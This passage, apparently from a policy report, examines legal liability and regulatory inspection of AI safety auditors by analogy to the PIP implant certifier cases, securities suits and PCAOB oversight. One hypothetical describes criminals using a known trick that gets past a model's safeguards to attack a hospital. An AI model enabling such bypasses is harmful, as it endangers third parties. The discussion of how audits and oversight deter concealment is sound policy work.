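In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court held that a magazine publisher owed ordinary care to buyers of a product it had endorsed. A woman had slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval, and she alleged that the shoes were dangerously slippery. Hearst, the publisher, had neither made nor sold them, but it profited from the seal and used it to assure readers that it had checked the products. The court refused to make Hearst liable without fault. It ruled before any trial, so the decision established only that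 the woman could sue.

AI auditors don't usually put seals on products. If a developer publicly displayed an auditor's seal, an injured user would have an argument against the auditor under *Hanberry* that a technical report to the developer would not support.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The largest test of a certifier's liability to injured people who were not its clients comes from Europe. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. According to DW's *PIP breast implants*, the scandal affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries.

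PIP had appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland as its "notified body", the private organisation that checks a manufacturer's quality system under EU rules before its products can carry the CE safety mark. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, recounts in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) that PIP switched to the approved gel before each inspection and hid the evidence.

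French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. PIP's insurer, Allianz, had to pay at most €3 million, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, or about €10 for each woman affected. The policy covered only harm in French territory, and the EU's top court let this restriction stand in 2020, as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*. The reinsurer Gen Re suggests that the lack of cover is one reason so many victims sued the certifier.

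Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the rules required of a certifier. The court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) found no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or read business records. But a certifier had to be alert, and once evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, it had to take every step necessary to do its job. The court's press summary, *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017), adds that certification exists to protect the people who receive the devices. National law determines whether they can claim damages from a careless certifier.

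Germany's highest civil court still dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017, because the lower court had found no warning signs that TÜV should have acted on. Three years later, the same court ruled on a claim by a health insurer seeking about €50,000 for replacement operations on 26 women. It held that patients had no claim under the contract between PIP and TÜV, since PIP had wanted access to the market, not protection for its patients. But it also held that a negligence claim was possible in principle, because the rules on certifiers existed partly to protect patients. The court sent the case back to Nuremberg.

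French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable for breast implants it had certified. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, leaving hundreds of women to repay their damages, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed the appeal decision in 2018. In a second case, the Toulon court ordered TÜV in 2017 to pay €3,000 each to more than 20,000 women. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that the appeal judges upheld TÜV's liability and accepted the claims of 13,456 women. They rejected the claims of another 6,205, who had not shown that their implants were the model TÜV had certified.

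The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) sets out the evidence that decided the matter. Criminal investigators had found that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had hidden its purchases of the industrial gel but had not falsified its records of the approved gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department that November and should have noticed the gap. A surprise visit or a simple question to the supplier would then have revealed the fraud. But the judges quashed the award of damages because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, more than three years before the audit at which it should have noticed the gap. They sent that part of the case to another court in Lyon.

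TÜV has always presented itself as a victim of a sophisticated fraud. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that French criminal courts convicted PIP and its managers of defrauding TÜV. But TÜV could still have been careless, since part of a certifier's job is to catch manufacturers that lie.

By 2017 French and German judges were applying the same EU rule, and much of the difference in their results came from the facts before them. According to the German file, TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French file included statements that TÜV's auditors had examined the purchasing department, and the Cour de cassation relied on this. So an auditor that examines the right records and misses the problem may face more legal risk than one that never examines them. This gives AI auditors a reason to accept narrow access.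 A firm that tests a model only through an external interface will never see, for example, a log showing that someone switched off the developer's monitoring.

In January 2026, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each over defective breast implants, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. The women's lawyer called it the first in a series of final awards. It came nearly 16 years after the fraud was discovered, though courts had ordered provisional payments earlier. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment due in 16 years costs an auditor about 22% as much as one due today.

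### Shareholder suits

Investors who buy shares in reliance on a bad audit sue mainly under two rules of American securities law. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. An accountant or other expert who agreed to have its report used in that statement is liable if its part is misleading. The investor doesn't have to prove that the expert was dishonest or even careless. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, call this liability "virtually absolute", but the expert can avoid it by proving that it investigated reasonably and believed what it said.

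Investors could sue an AI auditor under Section 11 only if the developer included the auditor's report in its registration statement with the auditor's written consent. A developer can leave the report out, and a cautious auditor can refuse consent, so these suits may be rare.

Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling shares and covers far more statements. An investor has to prove a false or misleading statement that mattered, a guilty state of mind ("scienter"), a link to a share purchase or sale, reliance on the statement, and a financial loss caused by the falsehood. Congress and the Supreme Court have made this claim much harder to bring against auditors.

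- In *Central Bank v. First Interstate* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue people who merely help somebody else commit fraud.
- The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 required investors to state, at the outset, facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of a guilty state of mind. In 2007, the Supreme Court explained that this inference must be at least as strong as any innocent explanation.
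- In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that only the person with "ultimate authority" over a statement makes it. An auditor who helped to write a client's misleading announcement is therefore not liable for making that statement.

Honigsberg and colleagues illustrate how strict the 1995 requirement can be with the case of Doral, a financial company that overstated its pre-tax income by about $920 million. A court dismissed the claim against Doral's auditor, PwC, because it seemed more plausible that Doral had fooled PwC along with everybody else. The timing also hurts investors, because courts rule on a request to dismiss before investors can demand the auditor's internal documents. Almost every case that gets past this stage settles.

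The researchers collected federal class actions that shareholders filed between January 1996 and June 2016 and looked up what each auditor paid.

| Cases filed | Auditors sued | Share of resolved cases in which the auditor paid | Known payments by auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | 73 | 77% | $760 million |
| 1999–2001 | 97 | 70% | $876 million |
| 2002–04 | 137 | 60% | $1,375 million |
| 2005–07 | 67 | 54% | $260 million |
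| 2008–10 | 86 | 35% | $275 million |
| 2011–13 | 67 | 38% | $21 million |
| 2014–June 2016 | 13 | 33% | $1 million |

The last row will have changed, because only six of those cases had ended, but the drop before it is too large to dismiss. Better audits might explain it, so the researchers looked at companies that had to correct their profits downwards by at least 10%. Shareholders became less likely to sue the auditor even after these serious errors. To isolate the effect of the *Janus* ruling, the researchers compared regions where courts had previously let investors sue auditors for substantial help with a false statement with regions where courts already took a stricter view. Auditors' liability fell more where *Janus* changed the law. The researchers found only limited evidence that the 2007 ruling had mattered.

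Between 2002 and 2015, auditors earned about $179 billion in audit fees and paid about $1.9 billion, or roughly 1% of those fees, to settle these cases. Their total litigation costs were higher, because the settlement figure excludes legal costs and other kinds of suit. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, estimated in 2008 that all litigation cost firms about 15% of revenue.

Under *Janus*, an embedded AI evaluator that lets the developer summarise its findings in the developer's own words has probably made no statement that investors can sue over, whereas one that publishes its own report has. Awkwardly, evaluators therefore face more legal risk when the developer can't edit their findings, although an honest auditor has little to fear from a fraud claim.

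### A hypothetical: the hospital and the shareholder

In a hypothetical case, a listed AI developer pays a small auditor $500,000 to assess whether its safeguards prevent criminals from using a new model for hacking. In the auditor's tests, one known trick gets past the safeguards in 6 of 200 attempts. The auditor doesn't investigate, and its public report calls the safeguards adequate. Four months later, criminals use the trick to build a tool that disables a hospital's computers for nine days. The hospital, which is not a customer of the developer, loses $20 million. The developer's share price falls from $100 to $85, and a shareholder who bought 10,000 shares after reading the report loses $150,000. The hospital and the shareholder both sue the auditor in an American court.

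The hospital would first have to show that the auditor owed it a duty of care. *Bily* would probably rule out a claim for purely financial loss, and section 324A requires physical harm. Lost income from cancelled operations doesn't qualify, and it is debatable whether locked computers count as damaged property. A patient injured by the shutdown would have a better claim. If the hospital can show physical harm, its best argument is that the developer relied on the audit when it released the model. It would be harder to argue that the auditor increased the risk, because many courts hold that an inspector who overlooks a danger does not increase it.

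To prove breach, the hospital has to show that a competent auditor would have investigated the six successes. The auditor's logs are strong evidence that it saw a warning, but the hospital still needs an expert to testify about how a competent auditor would respond to a 3% failure rate, and the auditor will find an expert who disagrees.

Causation may be even harder to prove. Suppose a careful auditor would have had a 75% chance of reporting the trick, the developer a 75% chance of blocking it once it was reported, and the criminals a 75% chance of failing once it was blocked. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that a careful audit would have saved the hospital is only 42%, which is below the usual standard of proof in civil cases. A jury might still find causation if it considered each step separately and didn't multiply the probabilities. The auditor could also blame the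 criminals, but this defence is weak because the developer hired the auditor to help keep criminals out.

If the hospital wins, the court has to divide the loss. It might assign 60% of the fault to the developer, 25% to the hospital for keeping poor backups and 15% to the auditor. In a state that makes each party pay only its own share, the auditor would owe $3 million.

A shareholder's ordinary negligence claim fails because the auditor published its report to the world and not to her, so it owed her no duty of care. Rule 10b-5 doesn't require a direct relationship between them. The auditor made the statement in its own report, so *Janus* doesn't protect it. The shareholder has to show that the auditor knew the safeguards were inadequate or was reckless. The logs could prove this, but she has to describe such facts in her complaint before she has any right to see the logs. Without a leak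 or a whistleblower, her case may end like the one against PwC.

She also has to connect the false statement to her loss. She read the report, so she can easily show that she relied on it. But the share price might have dropped because the attack frightened customers, whether or not anyone had audited the model. If her economist can attribute $5 of the $15 fall to the discovery that the safeguards were inadequate, her claim is worth $50,000. If she sues on behalf of everyone who bought shares in those four months, and they bought 40 million shares, the claim is worth $200 million, or 400 times the auditor's fee.

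If the developer had put the report into a registration statement with the auditor's consent, a buyer of the newly issued shares could sue the auditor under section 11. The buyer wouldn't have to prove the auditor's state of mind. To defend itself, the auditor would have to prove that it had investigated reasonably, and its logs would make that hard.

### What the auditor can actually pay

A $200 million judgment does little to deter an auditor with $2 million, because its owners or trustees can lose only what the organisation has and can then close it. If hiding a flaw carried a 10% chance of owing $20 million, the expected liability would be $2 million for a firm with ample assets but $200,000 for a firm that could pay only $2 million. If the client threatened to withdraw $1.5 million of business if the flaw were reported, the first firm would still do better by reporting it, while the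 second would do better by hiding it.

Contracts further reduce the threat that lawsuits pose to auditors. An auditor's contract may limit what the client can recover to the amount of the auditor's fee. That limit doesn't bind a hospital or other outsider that didn't sign the contract, so auditors may also ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to pay any such claims. A small non-profit may be unable to do audits without one. But an indemnity removes much of the financial penalty for carelessness, and it leaves the auditor dependent on the developer's goodwill when their interests diverge. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long held that an accountant is not independent of a client that agrees to cover the accountant's negligence.

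Insurance makes more money available to victims, and the EU rules in the implant case required certifiers to carry it unless the state took on the liability. But insurance weakens deterrence if careful and careless auditors pay the same premiums. Policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, so an auditor that hides a known flaw may have to pay from its own assets. This exclusion preserves the deterrent but may leave the victim with very little.

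TÜV became the main target partly because PIP had no money. In AI, the developer usually has more money than the auditor, and the largest developers are far richer than any specialist auditor. A lawyer for the hospital would therefore pursue the developer first and might treat the auditor mainly as a source of documents. California's SB 813 addresses how much an audit should count in a suit against the developer. The auditor becomes an attractive defendant if a disaster bankrupts the developer, but by then the claims would exceed what a small auditor could pay.

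### Careful by whose standard?

When investors accuse a financial auditor of negligence, it can answer that it followed the profession's auditing standards. AI auditors have no equivalent standards, which makes breach harder to prove but also means that a conscientious auditor can't be sure it has done enough. The law firm Hogan Lovells observes that courts often decide what was reasonable years after the event, when the technology and industry practice have advanced. A jury may therefore find an auditor's tests inadequate even if they were among the best available at the time.

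Until there are common standards, lawyers will probably judge an auditor against its own promises. An auditor that said it would test for a particular kind of misuse and skipped the test has clearly failed, so a careful lawyer will advise auditors to promise little.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued an AI auditor over a safety assessment. The class action that customers brought against Delve concerned security certificates, not the safety of an AI model. The absence of suits is weak evidence about the quality of AI audits, because there have been few audits and no court has decided whom an AI auditor owes a duty to. Charles River Associates' *AI-related securities litigation* (2026) describes a growing number of class actions in which investors accuse listed companies of misleading them about AI.

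### Protecting good-faith auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend legal "safe harbors" that would shield auditors from lawsuits over safety research and auditing done in good faith, but only if the auditors comply with established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which victims have no one to hold responsible.

Supporters of protecting auditors from lawsuits have a good example in Laventhol & Horwath, once the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States. It went bankrupt in 1990 because of costly lawsuits, according to Honigsberg and colleagues. AI auditing has far fewer firms, so losing one would matter more. A non-profit that takes no fee might reasonably refuse to examine a model if one mistake could bankrupt it. The work would then pass to large consultancies, which can bear the risk but have more business with developers to protect.

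Liability can also make reports worse. An auditor who fears being sued has reasons to avoid the hardest questions, add pages of qualifications and never say plainly that a risk is low. The resulting report may protect the auditor but be of little use to an official deciding whether a model should go on sale.

The case for liability is that it makes auditors pay for some of the harm their careless approvals cause other people. Without it, only reputation and regulators keep auditors honest, and neither is yet strong in AI. Research on whether liability makes audits and credit ratings more accurate can help estimate how much would be lost by removing it. Limiting immunity to auditors that follow best practices offers the public little protection while nobody has agreed what those practices are. If auditors write the practices themselves, they will be tempted to make them easy to meet.

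Much of the disagreement goes away if the law separates suits by developers, who can sue an auditor for disclosing a danger, from suits by victims, who can sue an auditor for failing to disclose one. Protecting auditors from developers' suits, at least when the auditors report serious dangers to officials in good faith, lowers W and makes it easier to be honest, while protecting them from victims' suits lowers L and makes it easier to stay silent. I think the first protection is worth having now, provided that it doesn't cover the careless release of trade secrets or instructions for an attack.

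The second is harder to justify in full. A compromise would limit damages for honest mistakes to an amount that a small auditor can insure, and leave liability uncapped when an auditor knowingly hides a flaw. This keeps Cardozo's distinction between carelessness and fraud. It also keeps the distinction's main difficulty, that victims need access to the auditor's records to tell which occurred. The law could make the cap conditional on auditors preserving their test logs, unredacted drafts and correspondence with the developer.

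## How regulators inspect and punish financial auditors

An auditor usually faces lawsuits or damage to its reputation only after something has gone visibly wrong and somebody has traced it to the audit. An inspector with a legal right to open the auditor's files can find a bad audit without either. The chance of a sanction (pS in the reporting condition) can therefore be much higher than the chance of losing a lawsuit.

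The best-studied inspector is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Before that, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another.

### From registration to sanction

A firm must register with the PCAOB before auditing a listed company. More than 1,600 firms worldwide have done so, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Registered firms can be inspected, and inspections follow the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*.

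Inspectors visit a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years otherwise. They choose which audits to examine, some at random and others because they look risky, and the firm has no say in the choice. In each audit, they pick areas that are complex or often go wrong, read the working papers (the auditor's own record of its evidence and reasoning) and question the people who did the work, but they don't redo the audit.

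If evidence seems to be missing, the inspectors discuss the gap with the firm. If they are still not satisfied, they describe it on a written comment form, and the firm may reply. The firm also has 30 days to challenge the draft report, as the former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Only part of the final report is public at first.

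| Part of the report | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed | Everyone, but without the audited company's name |
| I.B | Other breaches of auditing standards or rules | Everyone |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the independence rules | Everyone |
| II | Criticism of the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises staff or rewards partners | The firm alone for 12 months, then everyone if it hasn't fixed the problem |

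The 12-month delay gives a firm a strong reason to repair its controls, because the criticism stays secret permanently if the firm does so in time. But a company choosing an auditor during the delay doesn't know about the weakness. In September, the PCAOB (2026) released further parts of two older reports because quality-control problems remained after the deadline.

An inspection finding carries no penalty by itself, but inspectors who suspect serious misconduct can refer the matter to the PCAOB's enforcement staff. The board can then fine the firm, bar individuals or revoke the firm's registration.

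How much this deters an auditor depends heavily on how inspectors choose audits. Suppose they review 6% of audits at random and spot a hidden problem half the time. An auditor that hides a problem has a 3% chance of getting caught. If reporting it would cost $0.5 million of business, the penalty must exceed about $17 million to make hiding the worse choice. If inspectors can instead target risky audits well enough to reach 30% of those with something to hide, a penalty of about $3.3 million is enough. (These figures are invented.)

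### The PCAOB and the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the securities markets and supervises the PCAOB. It appoints the board's members, approves its rules and budget, and can review its inspection findings. The SEC investigates suspected wrongdoing by companies, their managers and their auditors, but it doesn't inspect audit firms on a regular cycle. It can ban an accountant from auditing the accounts that companies file with it, and it can take an auditor to court. Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group* cites the power to go to court as one way in which the SEC's jurisdiction is broader than the PCAOB's.

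The law requires the PCAOB to keep an investigation confidential until it reaches a settlement or a final decision. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in March 2026 that accounting firms therefore try to "slow roll" these cases, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). A firm that delays a case for three years can keep winning clients who don't know about it.

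The SEC began recruiting a new group that month to handle auditor cases. Ryan Wolfe, who oversees the group, said it would look for a "fundamental failure", such as an audit without the required second reviewer, and would probably not second-guess auditors' judgments. Such failures are easier to prove than bad judgment. But an auditor under pressure from a client may give in on a matter of judgment, such as whether a doubtful debt is worth its stated value, while still following every required procedure.

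### Evidence that inspection changes audits

Some of the best evidence on whether inspections improve audits comes from foreign auditors. Auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States have to register with the PCAOB, but for years some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), compared auditors open to inspection with auditors whose governments blocked it. Those open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings (statements that a client may not survive the coming year) and reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of managing their reported profits.

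Countries that admit inspectors differ in many other ways from countries that refuse them. But Lamoreaux found no difference in audit quality between the two groups before inspections began, so pre-existing national differences are unlikely to explain the result. The comparison also includes the effect of auditors knowing they could be inspected, which may matter as much as an inspection itself.

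Inspection may also drive out bad auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the 2002 reform. These auditors were worse on average than those that stayed, judging by their compliance with PCAOB rules and reviews of their work. After they left, their former clients were more likely to receive going-concern warnings from the new auditors. The reform changed many things at once, so some small firms may have left to avoid its paperwork. In Gujarat, by contrast, most of the improvement came from the same firms changing their behavior.

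In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), DeFond and Lennox studied audits of internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a payment. When inspectors found more deficiencies in an auditor's work on controls, the auditor later issued more adverse opinions, including to clients whose accounts were misstated. This suggests that auditors got better at identifying clients with real problems, rather than just failing more clients out of nervousness. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that auditors were doing more work.

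*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, tests whether the new inspections made investors trust audited profits more. If they did, a surprise in those profits should move the share price further. For example, profits 10% above expectations might raise a company's shares by 4% instead of 3% (invented figures). The inspections reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year, so the researchers could compare companies already covered with those not yet covered. Once a company was covered, investors responded more strongly to its earnings news, and trading around its annual reports increased. The study measures whether investors believed the accounts more, which is not quite the same as whether the accounts were more accurate.

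### Working papers and the audits behind them

An inspector sees a finished audit mainly through its working papers, so a firm can improve its inspection results by doing better audits or just by keeping better records. The PCAOB acknowledges that its inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the audited company published. They can't examine the company's own books, whereas in Gujarat a technician went back to the factory and measured the smoke again.

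Auditors can falsify the working papers that inspectors review. In February 2025, the PCAOB permanently barred an audit partner and fined him $10,000 for altering his before two inspections, CPA Practice Advisor reported.

A poor inspection result also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, covers 312 audits by the six largest American firms that inspectors reviewed in 2025. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 of the audits, but the 312 reviews led to only one corrected set of accounts. Most of the 39 companies had probably kept reasonable accounts. An auditor that signs off without enough evidence will usually be right if most of its clients are honest, but it will also approve the accounts of dishonest ones.

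Better audit working papers are a useful but incomplete sign of better audits. The 2017 study of internal controls is stronger evidence than any deficiency rate because it checks auditors' opinions against errors in their clients' accounts.

### The size and timing of penalties

Regulators' penalties for audit firms have varied enormously, as four cases from 2022 to 2024 illustrate.

| Firm | Misconduct | Main penalty | Date |
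|---|---|---|---|
| EY, United States | Staff cheated in ethics exams and other tests, and the firm misled the SEC about it | $100 million | June 2022 |
| EY, Germany | Breaches of professional duty in auditing the payments company Wirecard | €500,000 and a two-year ban on new audits of companies of public interest | April 2023 |
| BF Borgers, United States | Failed audits and fabricated records | $12 million from the firm, $2 million from its owner and permanent bans for both | May 2024 |
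| Prager Metis, United States | False claims to have followed auditing standards at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX | $745,000 | September 2024 |

EY's American firm received the largest penalty, in the case with the least obvious harm to investors. Its staff had shared answers to exams, including the ethics exam that accountants need for a licence. In 2019 the firm told the SEC that it had no current cheating problem, although an employee had just reported one, and it didn't correct the statement. No client's accounts were known to be wrong as a result. EY's German firm was fined less than 1% as much over its audits of Wirecard, where €1.9 billion that it had accepted as cash turned out not to exist.

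German and American regulators have different powers, which accounts for part of the gap. The difficulty of proving a violation probably matters too. Sharing an answer key is easy to prove, whereas a careless audit leads to years of argument about what a competent auditor would have done.

Even $100 million was small for EY, whose firms worldwide took in about $45 billion that year. The German penalty came almost three years after Wirecard collapsed in June 2020. EY could keep its existing clients in Germany, so the ban threatened its growth more than its current income.

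FTX failed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, and its auditor, Prager Metis, settled with the SEC 22 months later. FTX was a private company, so its audits fell outside the PCAOB's inspections, which cover the auditors of listed companies. Prager Metis also paid about $1.2 million for breaching independence rules with other clients. Its contracts with those clients included indemnities for the firm, and a small AI auditor might want similar protection from a developer.

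Only BF Borgers lost its business. The SEC found misconduct affecting more than 1,500 filings and barred the firm, which forced its listed clients to find new auditors. National Law Review's *Red Flags in Amended Annual Reports* describes one client, NEXT-ChemX, that had to wait because its new auditor had taken on many other former Borgers clients. NEXT-ChemX published its 2024 accounts without an audit opinion and didn't file an audited version until September 2026, more than two years after the bar. The corrections in that version included writing off about $523,000 in loans and interest.

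The trouble caused by losing one small firm helps explain why regulators have hesitated to close any of the Big Four since Arthur Andersen collapsed. They can instead ban a firm from taking new clients, which punishes the firm but lets it keep auditing its existing ones.

Inspections are also slow. The results of the 2025 inspections of the six largest firms came out in August 2026, and most of the audits inspected had finished before the inspectors arrived. An investor who relied on a deficient audit might learn about the deficiency more than a year later, and even then the inspection report wouldn't name the company.

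### Dependence on political support

Congress tried to protect the PCAOB from political pressure when it created the board. The PCAOB is a private corporation, and Congress doesn't appropriate its funding, as former board members and academics stressed in CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025). Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, so an auditor or its client can't punish the board by withholding money.

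But Congress can abolish the PCAOB, and nearly did in 2025. On 22 May the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have moved the board's work to the SEC. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision broke the limits on what a budget bill may contain (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). The provision would then have needed 60 votes in the Senate instead of a simple majority (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*).

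The SEC then acted without legislation, replacing all but one of the PCAOB's board members. In January, the SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% below the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%. The PCAOB has since adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB also planned to close the office that represents investors.

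Enforcement by the US audit regulator slowed after its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 cases over audits completed that year before she left, and five in the rest of the year under her acting successor. More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties came under Williams. She may have hurried to finish cases before leaving, which would exaggerate the contrast. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the board reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units in November 2026, including a "Super Intelligence Unit".

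Inspection results improved sharply over the same period. The rates below are the shares of inspected audits with a deficiency serious enough to appear in Part I.A. They come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*; Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*; and, for all firms in 2023, Thomson Reuters (2025), *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*.

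| Firms inspected | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| EY, US firm | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| BDO, US firm | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | – | 52% | 18% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | – | 24% | 26% |

Kramer suspects that inspectors, or the officials above them, went easier on the Big Four. He calculates that chance would produce such a fall about one time in 14,000. He notes that the board dated two of the four firms' reports 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July, although all four had carried the same date a year earlier. Late challenges by the firms could explain the different dates. One law firm told clients in July that there had "never been a better time" to contest findings. Kramer admits that his theory is speculative, since the process is secret.

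EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's deficiency rate was as low as 12% in 2020, so 8% is less extraordinary than it looks beside the figures for 2022 to 2024. The steep fall among smaller American firms suggests that inspectors didn't single out the Big Four for special treatment, though they may have become more lenient with all firms. A worldwide improvement in auditing is an unlikely explanation, because inspectors from 52 jurisdictions reported slightly more problems in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

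Outsiders can't tell whether a lower deficiency rate reflects better audits, more lenient inspectors or the selection of less risky audits for inspection. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has said that his staff are still trying to identify what produced the results. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors* reports that he spent 40 years at EY, and Kramer asks whether he recused himself from any decision on EY's report.

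Logothetis also wants inspectors to start with a firm's quality controls and use individual audits to confirm what they find (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The SEC approved changes to the underlying standard on 2 November (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). Inspecting controls could correct a problem across many audits at once, but it could also let a firm with excellent written procedures escape scrutiny of the audits where it ignored them.

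### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A common cause is that people move between regulators and audit firms, because inspectors need auditing experience and firms pay well to hire people who have worked as inspectors.

KPMG had poor inspection results, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspector who brought confidential material with him, including a list of KPMG audits that his former colleagues planned to inspect. Over the next two years, other PCAOB employees leaked more plans, and one of them was hoping for a job at KPMG. Senior partners had staff review and improve the papers for the listed audits before the inspectors came. The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner who had heard about the list reported it. In 2019, the SEC fined the firm $50 million for the scheme and for cheating in internal training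 exams.

Inspection loses most of its deterrent effect if the list of audits to be inspected leaks. If inspectors plan to review 60 of a firm's 1,000 audits, an auditor who doesn't know which ones has to take some care over all of them. An auditor with the list can tidy up those 60 files and knows that the other 940 won't be inspected that year. The inspectors then see an unusually good sample, and the published results mislead everybody who relies on them.

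### What an inspector needs, and what AI auditing has

An inspector of auditors needs agreed standards for an audit, records of what the auditor did, and staff who can repeat the work. AI auditing has some people who could repeat an auditor's work, but no agreed standards and no settled practice for keeping records.

PCAOB inspectors can call an audit deficient because professional standards specify what evidence an auditor needs before signing. An inspector reviewing an AI auditor's hacking tests would have no such standard for judging whether 200 attempts were enough or how much expert help the model should have had. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would help an inspector check an auditor's access, but not its conclusions.

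American law requires auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for at least seven years. In a voluntary AI audit, what the auditor keeps depends largely on the contract, and the most sensitive records may never leave the developer's computers. Even with the test logs, an inspector can repeat a test only on a saved copy of the system as it was, which normally only the developer has. Unless somebody requires the developer to keep that copy, the next update can make the audit impossible to repeat.

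The British and American government institutes already employ people who can test leading models, and METR and its peers could check one another's work. But repeating an audit takes specialists away from new audits, and the field is so small that inspectors will often have worked with the people they inspect, or hope to. Also, if inspectors of AI auditors took as long as the PCAOB does to publish their results, the developer would often have replaced the model before anyone learned that its audit was deficient.

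## How existing law can reach an AI auditor

Nobody inspects AI auditors the way the PCAOB inspects accountants. An AI auditor might still break an existing law, either a statute that requires audits or a general ban on deceiving customers. Illinois is the only American state with a statute that requires developers of leading AI models to hire an outside auditor.

### The Illinois audit requirement

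Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual audits of some AI developers. The requirement covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection of about 30 by 2027. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

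From 2028 the developer must also publish and follow a written framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

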